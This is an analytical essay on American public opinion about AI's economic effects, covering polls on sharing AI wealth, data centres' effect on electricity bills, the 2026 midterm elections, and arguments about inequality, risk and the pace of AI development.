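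Expectations also differ by income. Semafor reports that in an Ipsos poll for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, about 40% of workers paid at least $100,000 thought AI would improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those paid less than $50,000.

### Support for sharing the wealth

Most Americans think everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. In *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, Just Capital reports support of 65% overall, 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults preferred public ownership, share transfers and retraining.

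For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about Sanders's proposed bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69% of them supported it. The other half read that Sanders had proposed it, and 64% supported it. The difference could be chance, because each half had only about 850 people. Even when Sanders was named, 48% of Republicans supported the bill (Verasight, 2026).

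Support is probably weaker than the 69% figure suggests. Only 21% strongly supported the unnamed senator's bill. The question mentioned no costs, such as lower share prices for people with retirement accounts, and offered no "not sure" answer. Three other questions in the survey did offer that answer, and between 33% and 56% of respondents chose it. If a third of people had been unsure about the stock transfer and the rest had split as before, support would have been about 46%.

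### Jobs, safety and other worries

Pollsters seldom include wealth gaps in their lists of worries about AI, so it is hard to rank inequality against the rest. Verasight asked about six possible dangers, none of which was about who would get the money from AI. The share who were "very concerned" was 51% for cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, 48% for biological or chemical weapons, 47% for job loss and 46% for AI that people can no longer control. Verasight also asked about personal finances, and 25% said AI companies had made theirs worse, 12% said better and 63% saw no effect.

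Many people fear an AI catastrophe, but the share depends on the question. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

In a poll by the firm Change Research, about one in five people who answered in their own words raised job losses, automation or wealth going to AI's owners, according to *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*. The firm counted these answers together, so the figure doesn't show how many people mentioned wealth. Respondents may not draw much distinction between worries about jobs and worries about wealth. For example, someone might write that bosses will replace workers and keep the profits.

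In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues report an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom were shown a made-up politician's statement about AI and automation. A statement that the technology would worsen working conditions and destroy jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. An optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs lowered the demand for action by 2.6 points. Even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for redistribution, such as a universal income or higher minimum wages.

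So stories about who loses from AI change what people want from government. But the statements were mainly about jobs, and no participant read about shareholders' gains alone. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before AI companies were worth trillions and before public opinion of AI had soured as much as it has now.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Americans are less likely to support a local data centre, a building full of computers that run AI, if it would raise their energy bills. In a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one, but support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Around the start of June, YouGov found 60% against a data centre in their community and 24% in favour.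 City Journal puts opposition at about seven in ten, up more than 30 points in less than a year.

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a power company spends $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs $10 million a year, the company can spread its costs over more sales, and the price falls to 8.8 cents. If the company has to build a power plant and new lines for $40 million a year, the price rises to 11.2 cents.

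Most studies of past years found small effects or lower prices:

- EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund, found that doubling data centre capacity cut household electricity prices by about 4% between 2015 and 2024 (EPRI, 2026).
- Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that prices were lower in states where demand jumped between 2019 and 2024, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.
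- Researchers at Rutgers found no clear effect on household bills. Their two estimates for whole utility areas were an extra 35 cents a month and a saving of $2, and both could be chance (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026).
- Researchers at Georgia Tech found a small average rise in prices in a group of counties after the first data centre arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

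A University of Southern California study found that the first data centre in a place raised the part of the local wholesale electricity price that reflects crowded power lines by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the first year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. Utilities pay the wholesale price. If a utility passed on the whole increase, it would add about $2 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours, less than half of the $5 in the Politico question.

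Bills have risen mainly for other reasons, such as replacing old poles and wires and repairing storm damage, according to Latitude Media. But these studies mostly cover years before the largest AI data centres opened, and the grid may now have less room for them. Electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, which may mark a turning point, according to *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026). The clearest warning sign is in PJM, the grid that serves about 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Berkeley Lab's finding that growth in demand lowers prices doesn't hold there. The amount PJM pays power plants to be available has risen steeply, and E3 attributes part of the rise to growing demand, mostly from data centres.

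Politicians of both parties have objected to the public paying for data centres. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, promised while running for governor of Virginia to make data centres "pay their own way". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told voters not to believe any politician who said the public wouldn't end up paying. Counties in Georgia and Indiana and townships in Michigan have temporarily banned new data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimated in 2025 that this opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, most of them delayed.

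In response, Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price rises caused by their demand. A company can easily pay for a power line built for its own use, but it is much harder to work out what it owes when its demand raises the wholesale price for a whole region, because researchers disagree about the size of that effect.

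### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates evidently thought household costs and children were better campaign topics than the wealth of AI's owners, although talk of job losses can express some of the same resentment of that wealth.

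AI doesn't seem to have decided many races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, finds an effect only in some local races and ballot measures. Before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. So neither party could gain much from the issue unless voters changed their minds.

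AI companies and their investors also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stricter regulation. Transformer judges that the industry's groups did poorly and that groups campaigning for AI safety did well.

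### Does a widening gap show who will gain later?

AI has already made its owners much richer, while the benefits to most other people are still small or uncertain. Critics can argue that later gains may also go to shareholders. Company leaders' plans offer some support for this, since 72% of those Just Capital surveyed would put gains from AI into research and development and 54% into returns to shareholders.

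The best reply to concerns about inequality is that everyone can gain even as inequality grows. Early gains for shareholders don't rule out larger gains for buyers later. If Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create held for AI, a company valuation of $1.5 trillion would suggest about $68 trillion in benefits to society. If AI companies instead kept half of the value, the same valuation would suggest only $3 trillion.

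A high valuation is therefore compatible with the public gaining enormously or gaining little. The wealth gap shows who will receive the profits, but prices and wages are better evidence of AI's other effects on the public. So far, the rapid fall in the price of AI supports the reply, but the decline in hiring of young people for exposed jobs does not.

### Risks without a matching share

A person who owns no AI shares still faces the risks of AI, such as losing a job or living through a cyberattack. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a crisis that costs every household $200,000, an average loss of $2,000 a year. A household without shares gains $1,500 a year from cheaper services, so on average it loses $500. A household that also earns $1 million a year from AI shares gains nearly $1 million on average. The household with shares will want AI development to go faster and the one without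 will want it to slow down, even if they agree about the size of the risk.

Sanders's office projects an equal dividend of $1,029, which would leave the first household $529 ahead. That is an argument for sharing the wealth, although money can't make up for a risk of death.

Supporters of fast development reply that delay hurts the sick and the poor most. The history of HIV treatment and high-yielding seeds supports this argument, and a patient with Alzheimer's disease would gain far more from an early cure than from any dividend. The public seems to agree about medicine. In Verasight's survey, 61% were excited about AI's benefits for scientific research and 57% about its benefits for health care, but only 41% thought AI was having a positive effect on society overall.

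But slowing AI doesn't necessarily slow medicine. Scientists could still use existing models during a pause in training larger ones, and most of the wait for HIV drugs in Africa came after the drugs were discovered. The argument that slowing AI would delay cures is strongest against rules that would stop research on diseases, and weak against making a data centre pay for its own power lines. It is harder to judge for the most powerful general models, because the same system might help design both a drug and a weapon.

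### Wealth and political power

Some people would accept a large wealth gap for now but fear that it will become permanent, because owners of AI companies could use their money to defeat taxes that would redistribute it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital further. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June Fox News poll which found that voters now see big technology companies as a greater threat than big government.

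The usual reply is that the country should let AI grow and then share the gains by taxing the winners. This has some support in American history, since taxes and government payments have offset part of the rise in inequality since 1979. Wealthy interests also don't always get the policies they want. Republican leaders tried twice to stop states from regulating AI and failed both times, as Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump then signed an executive order asking for a national policy with minimal burdens on AI companies.

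Taxing the winners later will work only if voters can still make them pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both worry that voters will lose that power if the economy no longer needs workers. The industry's defeats in 2026 came on issues that voters could easily follow, and lobbying probably works better on details such as how the tax code treats shares that owners never sell. The reply is right about what taxes can do, but these risks are a reason to pass the tax rules early.

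### Restrictions that delay the benefits

Even someone who doesn't mind inequality might want the gains shared, because an angry public can slow AI down. According to Semafor, many chief executives fear a backlash if AI brings mass layoffs, higher energy prices or more inequality. Fortune connects an attack on Altman's home in April to a wave of anti-AI feeling. In a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, people who saw AI as an economic threat preferred regulations or bans to protect existing jobs, while optimists preferred help for workers who have to change jobs (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). If bans on data centres spread, research that needs a lot of computing could become slower and more expensive.

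But opinion may have turned against AI for reasons largely unrelated to inequality. Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults in October, found sharp rises in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and schools, especially among young adults (Park, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026). Party loyalty also matters. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Some Democrats may be reacting to a Republican president who opposes slowing AI down.

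Comparisons between countries also count against a simple link between inequality and public support for AI. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Many Latin American countries are far more unequal than most of Europe. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found more fear of the future in rich countries where many people use AI daily. People in countries whose economies have recently grown fast may expect new technology to raise their incomes, as earlier technology did.

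Inequality is probably one of several causes of Americans' distrust of AI, and sharing the wealth would win back only some of the lost support. A payment might persuade people who think AI's gains will go to others. It would do less to persuade parents worried about schools, or the 89% of people in Verasight's survey who want independent experts to review the most powerful AI systems before companies release them.
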